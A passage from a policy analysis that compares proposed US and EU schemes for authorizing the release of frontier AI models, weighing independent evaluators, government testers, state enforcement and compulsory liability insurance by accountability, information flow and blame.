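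The procedure makes it easier for the secretary to leave a model alone than to block it. To block a model, the secretary must put the facts and reasons in writing. According to the official summary, a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal requires a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. These are reasonable protections for a company facing large losses. But the summary describes no hearing for an IVO whose warning the secretary ignores, and the bill's requirement for written reasons covers a finding that a model is dangerous, not a decision to leave it alone.

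Congress could easily correct this by requiring the secretary to answer every IVO warning in writing within a few days and to send the answer to Congress. Like the weapons test office's reports, these answers would not guarantee action, but they would leave a record of who knew what.

Another reply is to have more than one enforcer. In a briefing on the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that state attorneys general should share enforcement so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure." Under the July bill, participating states could receive IVOs' reports and warnings and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but they could not issue emergency orders. This division seems good because it leaves one person responsible for the launch decision while letting others punish a developer that breaks the rules.

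State law raises the same choice. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The December texts would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Sara Jacobs, a supporter of the SAFE draft, said it would be "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Several sets of rules would mean more paperwork and some contradictory demands, but they would also offer some protection if a federal regulator lost its staff or became unwilling to act.

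### Insurance in place of a chosen auditor

A different approach would drop developer-chosen auditors and make every large developer buy liability insurance. The insurer would decide which tests to require before covering a model. Like an auditor, an insurer has to win the developer's business, but it also has to pay claims when it misjudges a model's risk.

Suppose a developer needs $1 billion of cover and the insurer thinks there is a 1 percent chance each year of a claim for the full amount. Covering that risk would cost an average of $10 million a year, before the insurer's expenses and profit. If careful testing convinced the insurer that the chance was only 0.2 percent, the cost would fall to $2 million. The developer would have a reason to pay for tests that would convince a skeptical outsider, and the insurer would have a reason to reject tests that were only for show.

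Insurers have less incentive to test for the worst disasters. If a model could do $100 billion in damage and the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer bears at most 1 percent of the loss. It gains nothing from tests that distinguish a $1 billion accident from one a hundred times worse. Compulsory cover of $100 billion would solve this in theory, but insurers might refuse to sell it, since a single flaw in a widely used model could produce many claims at once. They also have no record of past AI catastrophes on which to base a price.

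Insurance also pays only when someone is liable. If victims cannot show that a developer was at fault, the insurer risks little by covering a dangerous model. The SAFE draft's liability for unintended actions would therefore make insurance more effective, as would OpenAI's framework, which would not give developers blanket protection from liability for severe harms.

Compulsory insurance would turn insurers into private authorizers, because a developer without cover could not launch. Insurers would have no duty to publish what they found or to explain a refusal, and might treat a developer's secrets as a commercial advantage. Insurance looks most useful for moderate harms that happen often enough to price, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. It could be combined with a public authorizer that dealt with rarer and larger dangers. None of the experiments or inquiries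 examined so far compared insurers with auditors, so the case for compulsory insurance rests almost entirely on reasoning about incentives.

### Strengths and weaknesses of each design

The judgments below assume that Congress or the sponsor adopts each design roughly as described.

| Design | Accountability | Fragmentation | Information loss | Blame | Weakest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
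| FRONTIER Act, July | Good reporting, but the secretary can ignore a warning | High, since several bodies set the standard | Moderate; access is broad but the IVO must ask | Carelessness costs an IVO only its license | Whether licensing keeps hired evaluators honest |
| FRONTIER Act, December | Weaker, with no binding safety standard to miss | Probably high | Depends on IVOs' access | Easy to dispute what anyone should have done | How the revised rules would work |
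| MONITOR Act | Good, because someone must approve each release | Moderate | Depends on IVOs' access | Clear approver, who may hide behind the IVO | Whether officials would refuse a popular model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Mixed; the government judges its own tests | Low | Probably the least | Clear, if outsiders investigate | Long-term independence of embedded staff |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Weak outside a few extreme risks | Moderate | Depends on access | Officials can say the risk was not imminent | Whether anyone could prove imminence in time |
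| OpenAI's framework | Weak, as CAISI cannot stop a launch | Moderate | High if CAISI runs out of time | Developer, which makes the decision | CAISI's capacity |
| Industry-funded body | Weak; it answers to its members | Low within the industry | High toward government | Shared among members | Almost everything about its conduct |
| EU AI Act | Fairly good after release | Low | High before release | Developer first, then the Commission | Whether the Commission acts quickly |
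| Compulsory insurance | Weak toward the public | Moderate | High, since insurers need not publish | Insurer pays up to its limit | How insurers would price catastrophes |

The SAFE draft does best on information and fragmentation, the two most common problems when public services were divided, but it concentrates power in a department that answers to the president. Unless the law protected its evaluators, they would be as exposed to staff cuts as the weapons test office was. That office's successes also support the draft less than they may appear to, because the office's testers did not work for the official who approved production.

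The MONITOR Act keeps the evaluator and the authorizer separate, which makes it harder for a politician to suppress a bad result. Its success would depend on who chooses and pays the IVO, which the comparison by Hashim and colleagues leaves open. If the developer does, approval would depend on reports from evaluators with the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors before the experiment. If the regulator assigns evaluators and pays them from a common fund, the act would have stronger evidence behind it than any other design here, though that evidence would come from studies of factories and bonds rather than AI.

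The EU AI Act is the easiest to judge from experience, because the Commission already has its powers under the Act. The Act relies on the developer's own tests before a launch and on an outside authority afterwards, so it suits dangers that appear gradually and that a recall can undo. It would work badly in the invented case. If the sixth step turned out to be possible, an attacker would need only one evening with the model, and a developer that had published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could not take them back.
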